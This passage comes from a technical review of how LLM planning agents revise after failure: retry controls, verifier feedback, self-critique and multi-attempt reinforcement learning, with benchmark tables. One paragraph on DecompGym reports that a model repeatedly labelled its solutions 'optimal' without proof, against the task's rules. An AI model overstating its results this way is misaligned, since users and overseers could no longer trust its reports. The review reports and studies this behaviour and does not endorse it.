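The 36.4 percent figure isn't a strict upper limit on what replanning can achieve, because the human plans weren't written for this executor. One task was to find deals for the Great Escape amusement park on the website of its owner, Six Flags. The formal plan included selecting the park from a menu. The executor opened the menu but twice failed to select the park. The human plan only required reaching the park's own page, which may be possible without the menu. A revised plan can therefore sometimes avoid an action that the executor can't perform, but it helps much less if the executor would also misuse the next page.

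Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting the executor report that it is uncertain or that the page doesn't fit the plan. It could then request a new plan instead of having to choose another click.

All these success rates depend on a judge's verdicts. The researchers checked 50 verdicts on subgoals and 50 on whole tasks by hand, and agreed with 82 percent of those on subgoals and 86 percent of those on whole tasks. With a sample of 50, the true agreement on whole tasks could plausibly be from about 74 to 93 percent.

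Errors of this kind can make replanning look better than it is. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one failure in ten. If 64 of 100 tasks fail and the agent fails all of them again after revising its subgoals, the judge will accept about six of the new failures, and the measured success rate will rise by about 6 percentage points. The 50 checked verdicts give only the overall rate of agreement, so the size of this effect in the study is unknown.

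### Corrections from a symbolic verifier

In tasks with exact rules, a program can find faults in a plan before anyone runs it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, built a loop in which a symbolic verifier checks the plan and turns each error into an instruction for the language model. The system first translates the formal rules of the task into English, and the model writes a sequence of actions. The verifier then makes three checks:

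- The actions and objects have valid names, and each action has the right parameters.
- A simulation of the plan finds that every action is possible when its turn comes.
- A goal recogniser, a program that infers a plan's purpose from its actions, picks the intended goal from a list of candidates.

In the egg example, the simulation would catch a plan that heats the egg while the robot is still at the countertop. The goal recogniser might catch a plan that heats a mug, because the plan's actions fit the goal "hot mug on the table" better than "hot egg on the table". The next prompt contains the task, the previous plans and the corrections. The loop stops when the plan passes or after five rounds of revision.

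The main test was Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. In every condition compared below, the model received the rules in English, so only the feedback loop differed. A valid plan reaches the goal without breaking a rule, and an optimal plan is also as short as possible.

| Model | Valid plans, without and with feedback | Optimal plans, without and with feedback |
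|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.0% → 69.5% | 42.0% → 49.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 80.2% → 94.7% | 53.5% → 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% → 100% | 91.3% → 97.2% |

Feedback raised the share of valid plans by 14.5 percentage points for two of the models and by 6 points for DeepSeek-R1, which had little room to improve. The loop also allowed the models up to five more tries, which probably account for part of the gain.

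The value of the whole system, including the English rules, is less certain. GPT-4o without either component solved 53.3 percent of Blocksworld problems in this experiment but 35.5 percent elsewhere in the paper. With the full system it solved 69.5 percent in both, so the gain is either about 16 or 34 points.

Corrections helped much less when a model didn't understand the actions well enough to work out how to respond to an exact error message. In a version of Blocksworld that replaces the names of actions and facts with arbitrary words, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved no problems without the system and only about 4 percent with it. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 43.3 to 65.5 percent.

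Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that further revision can break a plan that already works. When the loop stopped at the first valid plan, 71.3 percent of the final plans were valid and 50.7 percent were optimal. When it continued until it found an optimal plan or ran out of rounds, the optimal share rose to 54.7 percent, but the valid share fell to 63.2 percent because some revisions meant to shorten a valid plan made it invalid. Since the verifier detects valid plans, the program could avoid this loss by saving the last valid plan and returning to it if it finds nothing better.

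The same kind of feedback can also be used to train the model. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses one language model in three roles, as actor, judge and editor. A formal solver tests whether the output can be executed, and the results serve as training signals for checking and repair.

A verifier can test a plan only against its own description of the world. If this description places an egg in the fridge, the verifier will approve the plan that sends the robot there. After the search fails, the system would have to update the description to show that the fridge has no eggs. The verifier would then reject any new plan that takes an egg from the fridge, whatever probability the language model gives it. Such a description is easy to maintain for a few blocks on a table but much harder for a live website, where pages can change between attempts.

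## Testing whether revision beats trying again

If a planner succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails six times in a row is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. It therefore solves about 88 percent of tasks within six attempts without learning anything. A revision loop that raised the same planner's success rate from 30 to 88 percent within six attempts would have done no better than retrying.

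This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Usually some tasks are easy for a planner and others are nearly impossible, and then retrying helps less:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within six |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 88% |
| 50% on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 30% | 73% |
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

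Real planners can fall almost anywhere in this range. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, buy products in the WebShop simulator. It succeeded on 28 percent of its first attempts. The formula predicts 86 percent within six attempts, but the model reached only 39 percent. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a small model write programs for a simulated robot arm. Its success rate rose from 19.3 percent to 73.1 percent within six attempts, close to the 72 percent the formula predicts. The first-attempt rate therefore doesn't show how much retrying will help, so researchers have to run the retries and count the successes.

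### The controls a fair test needs

A planner can improve over several attempts for reasons other than learning from its failures. Five controls help to rule these out:

- **Memory-free retry.** The number of attempts must be the same as in the revision loop. The study of replanning on live websites lacked this control.
- **Matched token budgets.** Writing reflections takes extra model calls, and including them makes every later prompt longer. The memory-free planner should be allowed to spend the same number of tokens, which often gives it more attempts.
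- **Feedback from a different failure.** The egg robot could receive advice written after another robot failed to find a mug. If this works equally well, the robot is benefiting from general advice about searching and not from a diagnosis of its own mistake.
- **The same advice from the start.** "Search each place once" could go into the first prompt. If that works equally well, the robot doesn't have to fail first.
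- **No hidden use of the correct answer.** Many experiments stop at the first success, which a program recognises by checking against the known goal or answer. A user without such a program wouldn't know when to stop or which attempt to keep. It is especially misleading to compare a loop that has this help with a single attempt that doesn't.

### Six attempts on web tasks

Bai and colleagues used two existing benchmarks to compare retrying without memory to three ways of using written notes. MiniWoB has 64 kinds of small computer-control task, and they ran ten cases of each. Every MiniWoB retry uses a new example of the same kind of task, so the details change. In WebShop, they used 100 shopping goals, and each goal stays the same across attempts.

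The methods compared were Reflexion, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a single sheet of notes after each failure. All of them shared the same first attempt on each task, so that a lucky start couldn't favour one of them, and then had up to five retries. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet normally carry lessons from one task to another, but here they could use only failures on the current task or, in MiniWoB, the current kind of task.

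| Model and benchmark | First attempt | Memory-free retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 75.5% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 61.7% | 82.5% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 62.3% | 82.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 39% | 45% | 51% | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 28% | 39% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
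| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 33% | 50% | 46% | 39% | 45% |

All three methods beat retrying in some settings and lost to it in others. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion beat memory-free retry by 16 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 25). With GLM-4.7-FlashX on the same goals, it trailed retry by 4 points, though the interval for the difference (−12 to +4) includes zero.

Six of the 18 comparisons with retrying had intervals that excluded zero. Four were gains, and the two losses were both for Dynamic Cheatsheet with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 comparisons. The intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the randomness of the models, because the researchers ran each method only once in each setting.

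Reflexion and memory-free retry had the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens. In the setting where Reflexion gained 16 points, it used 3.6 times as many tokens. With that many tokens, the memory-free agent could have made more than 20 attempts at each unsolved goal instead of six. It was solving only about two more goals per round, and this rate would probably have fallen as the easier goals ran out, so it is unclear whether the extra attempts would have closed the gap.

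### Showing reflections only some of the time

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues kept writing reflections after each failure but varied how often the agent saw them. Before each retry, a random draw decided whether the prompt would include them. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an older small model, and attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 HotPotQA questions, which require information from several Wikipedia passages.

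| Chance that a retry includes the reflections | ALFWorld, solved within six attempts | HotPotQA, solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.1% | 49% |
| 75% | 81.3% | 45% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 49% |
| 25% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 50% |

Reflections helped most in the early rounds. After three attempts on ALFWorld, the agent that always saw them had solved 76.1 percent of tasks, compared with 67.2 percent for the one that never did. The agent with reflections then solved no additional tasks in the last three rounds, while the agent without them kept improving and almost caught up.

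The 75 percent schedule had the best final result on ALFWorld, 6.7 points above never showing reflections, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−2.2 to +15.7). Its lead in average success over all six rounds was clearer, at 7.1 points (0.9 to 13.3). On HotPotQA, the final results differed by at most 5 points and showed no consistent pattern.

The agent repeated itself less when it saw its reflections. Under the three mixed schedules on ALFWorld, about 38 percent of retries without reflections exactly copied an earlier failed sequence of actions, compared with 11 percent of retries with reflections. None of the 304 exact copies succeeded, and only about a fifth of the changed sequences did.

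Bai and colleagues also found that the schedules solved different tasks. Of the 58 ALFWorld tasks that failed at first, the best schedule later solved 33, and all five together solved 49. They take this as evidence of a trade-off between using a lesson and exploring alternatives. Chance could produce the same pattern, because five runs of a single schedule would also solve different tasks, and together they would have five times as many retries as one run.

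### VEX²: dividing up the remaining attempts

A reflection usually gives one explanation of a failure, and if that explanation is wrong, it can spoil every later attempt. Bai and colleagues designed VEX² to keep alternatives open. After each failure, a language model receives the logs of all failed attempts and the number of attempts left. It lists several strategies, divides the remaining attempts among them, and writes advice for the next attempt.

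In one WebShop run, the agent had to buy a foundation in the shade MN4. It selected the right shade, but the purchase failed. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to finding a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the same product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The agent bought a different product in the same shade and succeeded.

For the egg robot, the model might assign three attempts to the countertops, two to the cabinets and none to the fridge. The model writes a new allocation after each failure, and the program doesn't enforce any of them.

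| Model and benchmark | Solved within six | Gain over memory-free retry (95% interval) | Gain over Reflexion (95% interval) | Tokens compared with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 93.9% | +6.6 (2.2 to 12.0) | +5.0 (1.9 to 8.8) | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 87.0% | +4.5 (0.5 to 9.4) | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.8) | 4.1 times |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 84.1% | +1.6 (−1.1 to 4.4) | +2.8 (0.8 to 5.2) | 3.8 times |
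| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 61% | +16 (9 to 23) | +10 (5 to 16) | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 56% | +17 (10 to 25) | +1 (−8 to 10) | 2.4 times |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 58% | +8 (−1 to 17) | +12 (2 to 22) | 1.6 times |

VEX² was the only method with a higher success rate than retrying in all six settings, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in four of them. With GPT-5.4 nano, it was hardly better than Reflexion. These comparisons test the whole prompt, including its three worked examples, so they don't show whether dividing up the attempts is what helps. The same group built the benchmark and the method, and VEX²'s higher token use raises the same doubt as Reflexion's.

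### The right advice from the wrong failure

Aphale and Singh tested whether advice has to match the failure. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, wrote Python programs that made a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. The researchers collected 252 failed programs and gave the model up to five retries for each. They reset the scene before every retry, and in most conditions the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

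To generate feedback, a program assigned each failure one of 14 labels and looked up the corresponding short instruction in a fixed table. For example, if the robot had grasped the cube but not raised it, the instruction was to call the lift function after the grasp.

| Added to the retry prompt | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% |
| Advice for the current failure | 85.3% |
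| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| The programming rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
| Advice for the current failure, plus the failed program and an instruction to edit it | 21.4% |

The feedback recovered 17 percentage points more failures than memory-free retry, and about 15 points more when both methods had the same token budget. But mismatched and fixed advice did just as well, so the robot seems to have benefited from general instructions for the task. Matching may still have a small benefit, since the interval for the difference between matched and mismatched advice runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points. The labels were also coarse, so a more detailed diagnosis might have helped more.

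The advice also helped when it was given before any failure. On 700 new scenes, adding the fixed advice to the first prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3 to 36.9 percent. Within six attempts, success was 92.4 percent with advice from the start, 89.6 percent with feedback after each failure, and 73.1 percent with memory-free retry. The difference between early advice and feedback after failure wasn't statistically significant, but early advice used about a fifth fewer tokens per solved scene. The early prompt also had a longer general instruction, which may explain part of its effect.

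Bad feedback was worse than none in a task where the robot had to fit a nut. The robot needed to grip the nut by its rim, but after a failed grasp it was instructed to grip the object's centre. The model recovered from 82.5 percent of its failures with this feedback and 97.5 percent without it.

In an earlier round of tests, the model also wrote its own reflections. It recovered in 56.0 percent of cases with these reflections, compared with 70.6 percent when it retried without memory.

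### Why small models do better without their failed programs

Editing the old program did very badly in the robot study, but that condition changed the instruction as well as the information. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these factors more carefully. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote short Python programs for 378 tasks, with up to eight retries. Each condition added one thing to the condition before it:

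| Shown to the model after a failure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower when they were shown the failed program. Showing the test results, which state the failing input and the expected output, gave no statistically significant improvement over saying only that the program had failed. The 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well in every condition, but the condition with a written diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens as plain retrying.

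When the prompt included a model's failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to that program, compared with 2 to 14 percent when the prompt contained only the task. Verma calls this *anchoring*, and it fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models tend to copy the attempts in their prompt, whatever those attempts scored. Adding solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause.

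Verma repeated the test with another family of models and found that seeing a failed program lowered performance most for the models with the worst first attempts. A better model's failed program is often nearly right, so staying close to it does less harm.

Whether revision appears to help depends on what it is compared with. The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when retrying with test results than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with eight memory-free retries. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, where both Self-Refine and Reflexion did worse than repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

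### Stronger models and feedback that names the fault

Results from small models may not hold for current ones. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 81 optimisation problems, such as choosing where to open facilities or how to cut material with little waste. Each model had to write a solver using a prescribed method that splits the problem into a main problem and subproblems. The solver had 60 seconds to find a valid solution within 1 percent of the best possible value. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, also checked that the code followed the method.

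After a failure, one version of the agent started again from the original task. In another version, the same model read the failed code, its output and any comments from the judge, and wrote a diagnosis, which was passed to the next attempt along with the old code. Both versions shared the first attempt, which succeeded in 853 of the 972 combinations of model and problem.

| Attempts allowed | Solved by starting again | Solved with reflection | Lead of reflection |
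|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853 | 853 | 0 |
| 2 | 920 | 947 | 27 |
| 3 | 936 | 963 | 27 |
| 10 | 963 | 970 | 7 |

The first retry solved 94 of the 119 failed problems with reflection and 67 without it. This lead of 27 problems later shrank to 7 because retrying without memory gradually caught up and few unsolved problems remained. Over all retries, 66 percent succeeded with reflection and 39 percent without. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem on the first attempt, so revision could not improve their results.

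Reflection helped more when the feedback explained what was wrong. When the judge rejected the method, it explained the problem, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the solution wasn't good enough, the feedback indicated only that it had missed the target, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases.

Much of reflection's advantage arose because Claude Sonnet 5 often labelled its solution "optimal" when its program had not proved this. The task description prohibited such labels, but on one problem the model did so in all ten attempts without memory. With reflection, it read the judge's objection and added the missing check on its second attempt. If the study had accepted the unproven labels, reflection's lead after two attempts would have been 8 instead of 27.

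With reflection, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 27 percent more tokens per problem but finished slightly sooner because it needed fewer attempts. Each combination had only one run, and the reflection version received both the old code and the advice, so it's unclear which of them helped.

The stopping rule also used the known best value for each problem. Both versions had this information, so the comparison between them is fair, but someone solving a new problem wouldn't know whether a solution was within 1 percent of the best.

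Telling a model to reflect adds little when it receives no new information. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 set up 110 fluid simulations. It succeeded in 96.4 percent of cases whether or not it was told to review its files before running them. Requiring it to read a relevant tutorial first helped far more. Without tutorials, it succeeded in only 80.9 percent of cases.

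Letting the model run the simulation software up to ten times instead of two, and see the error messages, raised success from 71.8 percent to 96.4 percent. Some of this gain came from complex cases that need more than two runs even when nothing goes wrong, rather than from repairing errors. The study also had no control in which the model tried again without memory of its earlier attempts.

### Can a model criticise its own plans?

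In all these experiments, a program, a simulator or a separate judge decided when an attempt had succeeded. Researchers have disagreed about whether a planner can judge its own plan before anyone runs it.

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle. The model wrote a plan, then criticised and revised it until it approved the plan or reached 15 rounds. It solved 55 problems this way, compared with 40 in a single try and 88 when an exact verifier did the checking. The model approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that the extra tries alone might explain the gain from 40 to 55.

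*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) added the memory-free control and two other kinds of problem. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

| Method, with GPT-4 | Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| The model criticises its own answers | 55% | 2% | 3% |
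| An exact verifier says only that the answer is wrong | 60% | 38% | 36% |
| An exact verifier names the first error | 87% | 37% | 38% |
| Memory-free retry, up to 15 tries with an exact verifier | 68% | 40% | 28% |
| Memory-free retry, up to 25 tries with an exact verifier | 72% | 44% | 42% |

On graph colouring, the model rejected nearly every correct answer and replaced it with a worse one. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of revision loops comes from many guesses and a reliable verifier, not from the criticism. This fits the results on graph colouring and the Game of 24, but not on Blocksworld, where the model solved 19 more problems when feedback named the first error than when it retried without memory of past attempts, given the same number of tries.

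A revision loop also gives a checker more chances to approve an invalid plan. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 approved about 19 percent of invalid Blocksworld plans. If a planner writes 15 invalid plans and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.81¹⁵, or about 96 percent. This may be one reason the model had approved so many of the invalid final plans in the 2023 study.

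In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported much better results with models from October 2024. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8 to 85.5 percent without an outside checker. Taking a majority vote over five critiques at each round raised it to 89.3 percent, close to the 91.5 percent reached with an exact verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0 to 89.5 percent, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

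The models were newer than GPT-4, and the planning prompt contained 16 worked examples instead of one. The largest difference seems to be the instructions for checking. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the rules of the puzzle and let the model criticise the plan in any way it liked. Bohnet and colleagues told it to take each action in order, look up what must be true before that action, check whether it is true, and write down the resulting state. They then removed parts of these instructions, using problems with up to seven blocks, where the first plan was right about 56 percent of the time:

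| Instructions for the critique | Success after up to ten rounds of critique |
|---|---|
| The puzzle's rules and the full checking procedure | 79.5% |
| The checking procedure without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify every action | 64.0% |
| Only a general instruction to reason about the plan | 57.5% |

The gain almost disappeared when the model was given only the general instruction. The checking procedure makes the model simulate the plan, as a symbolic verifier would, while the general instruction leaves it to judge whether the plan looks right. False approvals were still the most common error.

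The two sets of results are compatible because GPT-4 judged plans poorly with a loose prompt, while later models judged them fairly well with a strict one. Bohnet and colleagues did not test retrying without memory of earlier attempts, using the same self-check to decide when to stop. Their study therefore shows that a model can recognise many of its own bad plans, but not that its criticism leads to a better next plan than a fresh try would.

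The procedure also requires explicit rules and, like a symbolic verifier, it can't reveal that an egg isn't in the fridge.

Even correct feedback at every step may add little. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems, with three minutes for each. When the model wrote complete plans and started over whenever a validator rejected one, it solved 63.7 percent. When it tried one action at a time in a simulator, saw the resulting state and could reset, it solved 66.7 percent, or three more problems, and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem.

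The simulator showed what each action did but not whether the action was a good choice. The model gave up early on six problems that it either wrongly treated as impossible or couldn't solve, and retrying without memory solved four of them. A conventional planning program solved 85.3 percent of all problems.

### When to revise and when to try again

Revision helps most when a planner would otherwise repeat the same mistake. Suppose the egg robot goes to the fridge and gets stuck there in 95 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of six memory-free attempts succeeds is then only 26 percent, while a note that the fridge contains no egg could solve the problem on the second attempt. If the robot instead loses its grip at random in 70 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in six is 88 percent, and a reflection would add little. A few memory-free retries are a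 simple way to find out which kind of failure a planner has.

The failure also has to reveal something that nobody could have put in the first prompt. "Search each place once" is useful advice in any kitchen, so it belongs in that prompt. The planner can only learn that a particular fridge has no egg by looking, but knowing this helps only if the next attempt is in the same kitchen. This may partly explain why Reflexion's largest gain was on WebShop, where the goal stays the same, and its effects on MiniWoB were small, though MiniWoB also had less room for improvement.

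The time and risk involved in each attempt also matter. If attempts are quick and harmless and a program can recognise success, retrying without memory is hard to beat, especially with a small model. A real robot may take several minutes per attempt and can break an egg it is handling, so solving the task on the second try instead of the sixth justifies using many extra tokens. In the ALFWorld and DecompGym experiments, reflection had its largest lead after two or three attempts, which is when such a robot would need it.

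## Training a planner to learn from its attempts

Small models often gain little from reflecting on their failures, perhaps because nobody has trained them to. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Within three attempts, the untrained model solved 12.9 percent of puzzles by retrying and 12.1 percent with Reflexion. The model solved 44.1 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.9 percent after training across several attempts.

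### Why ordinary training discourages exploration

Many training methods for language-model agents sample a group of independent attempts at the same task, then reinforce those that score above the group's average and discourage those below it.

Suppose two robots that need an egg both run out of steps. One has searched the fridge repeatedly, while the other has gone round the kitchen and seen the egg on the countertop just before the end. Both score 0, so if any other robot in the group succeeded, the update discourages both behaviours equally. The robot that saw the egg could have succeeded quickly on a second attempt, but ordinary training doesn't give it one, so the discovery earns no reward.

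This kind of training also makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to gain from retrying. GiGPO, the method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization*, compares a model's whole attempts and the different actions it took in the same state. After GiGPO training, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 73.4 percent of its first attempts on WebShop, and two more attempts raised its success rate only to 75.2 percent.

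### LaMer: credit from later attempts

Jiang and colleagues call their method LaMer. It is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns how to adapt to new tasks. Training works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. If the attempt fails, the model writes a reflection with an improved plan.
3. The environment returns to the same starting state, and the model tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt.
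4. The series ends at the first success or after three attempts.
5. The update credits each action with the rewards that followed it, including those from later attempts.

The return for the action at step t of attempt n is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ γ^(m−n) · g(m, 0)

where the sum runs over all later attempts m. The term g(n, t) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of attempt n, and g(m, 0) is the same quantity for the whole of attempt m. The constant γ discounts rewards from one attempt to the next. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.6 and gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

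Here is a series of three attempts at the egg task, leaving out the discount within each attempt:

| Attempt | What happens | Return in ordinary training | Return in LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot finds the egg but runs out of steps | 0 | 0 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 |
| 2 | It heats the egg but drops it | 0 | 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| 3 | It serves the egg | 10 | 10 |

The discount, γ, determines how much exploration is worth. Suppose one robot guesses where the egg is and succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts. Another spends its whole first attempt looking round the kitchen and always succeeds on the second. In ordinary training, the first attempt is worth 3 to the robot that guesses and 0 to the one that explores. In LaMer, with γ at 0.6, the whole series of attempts is worth 4.8 to the robot that guesses and 6 to the one that explores. If γ were 0.4, guessing would be worth slightly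 more than exploring, 4.1 compared with 4. In the experiments, a γ of about 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, while 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper, where the player has to work out where the mines are.

LaMer also trains the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO. Both used 24 attempts per task for each update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

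| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | GiGPO with memory, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer beat GiGPO by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and WebShop figures.) In a fairer comparison, where the GiGPO model has the same memory of earlier attempts and reflections, LaMer leads by 8, 14 and 15 points, so most of the gain came from the training rather than from the memory alone.

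The most informative ablation changed what the memory contained, both in training and in testing:

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Models that saw only their reflections did best on all three tasks. On Sokoban, a model that saw only its earlier attempts did worse than GiGPO without any memory. This fits the finding that untrained models tend to copy failed attempts in their prompt, and suggests that training across attempts doesn't fully stop them from copying.

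### MAGE: a reward for improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward a model for doing better than it did on the attempt before. If R(n) is the score of attempt n, the reward is

R(n) − R(n − 1), with R(0) = 0

Adding these rewards over three attempts gives

R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(3) − R(2)] = R(3)

Every score except the last cancels, much as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping, so whether an early attempt succeeds or fails doesn't affect the sum. The model can therefore use its first two attempts to gather information, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may do worse than other methods on those attempts.

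That sum is the objective stated in the paper, but the return that MAGE uses for training discounts later attempts by 0.6, so the cancellation is only partial. If each later attempt contributes only its own improvement, as in LaMer's formula, the return at the start of the series is

0.4 R(1) + 0.24 R(2) + 0.36 R(3)

The formula printed in the paper differs slightly. It adds the full return of each later attempt, which already includes the attempts after it, so the last improvement counts twice:

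0.4 R(1) − 0.12 R(2) + 0.72 R(3)

The table compares the three versions, with a score of 10 for success and 0 for failure. (MAGE itself gives −10 for a failure.)

| Scores | Undiscounted sum | Discounted as in LaMer | Discounted as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

Without the discount, a robot that serves the egg only on its third attempt earns as much as one that serves it every time, but with either discounted version it earns less. MAGE's training therefore weakens the incentive to succeed early but doesn't remove it. The printed version also, oddly, gives the second score a negative weight, so success, failure and success would earn 11.2, more than three successes.

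Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B. On WebShop, it succeeded on 66.4 percent of first attempts and solved every task within five attempts. On Sokoban, success rose from 40.6 percent on the first attempt to 77.3 percent by the last, compared with 71.9 percent for GiGPO and 68.8 percent for LaMer.

In its main ablation, MAGE replaced the reward for improvement with LaMer's kind of reward and kept everything else the same. On ALFWorld, the final success rate fell only from 91.4 to 89.8 percent. On WebShop, the difference was much larger, because the model with LaMer's reward improved by only about 0.8 points between its first and last attempts. But in LaMer's own paper, the same base model improved by 21 points on WebShop in three attempts. The weak result may reflect MAGE's experimental setup, so it's poor evidence that rewarding improvement is generally better.

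### HiPER: credit for keeping, choosing and acting

LaMer and MAGE spread credit across attempts, but a planner also has to learn which of its decisions within an attempt were good. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes at every step whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the current subgoal, and an action. The model is rewarded only for the final outcome, and each kind of decision gets its own advantage.

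The method trains two value estimates. V_low(s, o) is the expected return from state s if the model continues with subgoal o. V_high(s) is the expected return if it chooses a new subgoal there.

Suppose the egg robot has just found the fridge empty, and its subgoal is "take an egg from the fridge". V_low is 0.1, because little can come of this subgoal, and V_high is 0.6. Ignoring discounting and looking only one decision ahead, HiPER assigns credit like this:

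- **Keeping or switching.** The gain from switching is V_high − V_low = 0.5. If the model currently switches with a probability of 0.2, switching gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4, and keeping gets (0 − 0.2) × 0.5 = −0.1.
- **Choosing a new subgoal.** The robot switches to "find an egg on the countertop" and completes it. It has earned no reward yet, but V_high is now 0.8. The choice of subgoal gets 0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
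- **Acting.** One step towards the countertop raises V_low for the new subgoal from 0.65 to 0.75, so that action gets 0.1. The last action under a subgoal uses V_high for the next state, which connects it to the rest of the plan.

The full method combines estimates over many steps. Peng and colleagues prove that the average update is correct when the value estimates are exact and the method uses complete returns. Under similar assumptions, the advantages for actions are no noisier than those from ordinary training.

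With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 percent for GiGPO. The ablation gave other methods the same three-part output format. It used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on ALFWorld:

| Training method | Ordinary format | HiPER's format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method with one value estimate | 68.2% | 81.3% |
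| GRPO, which compares whole attempts | 71.1% | 69.8% |
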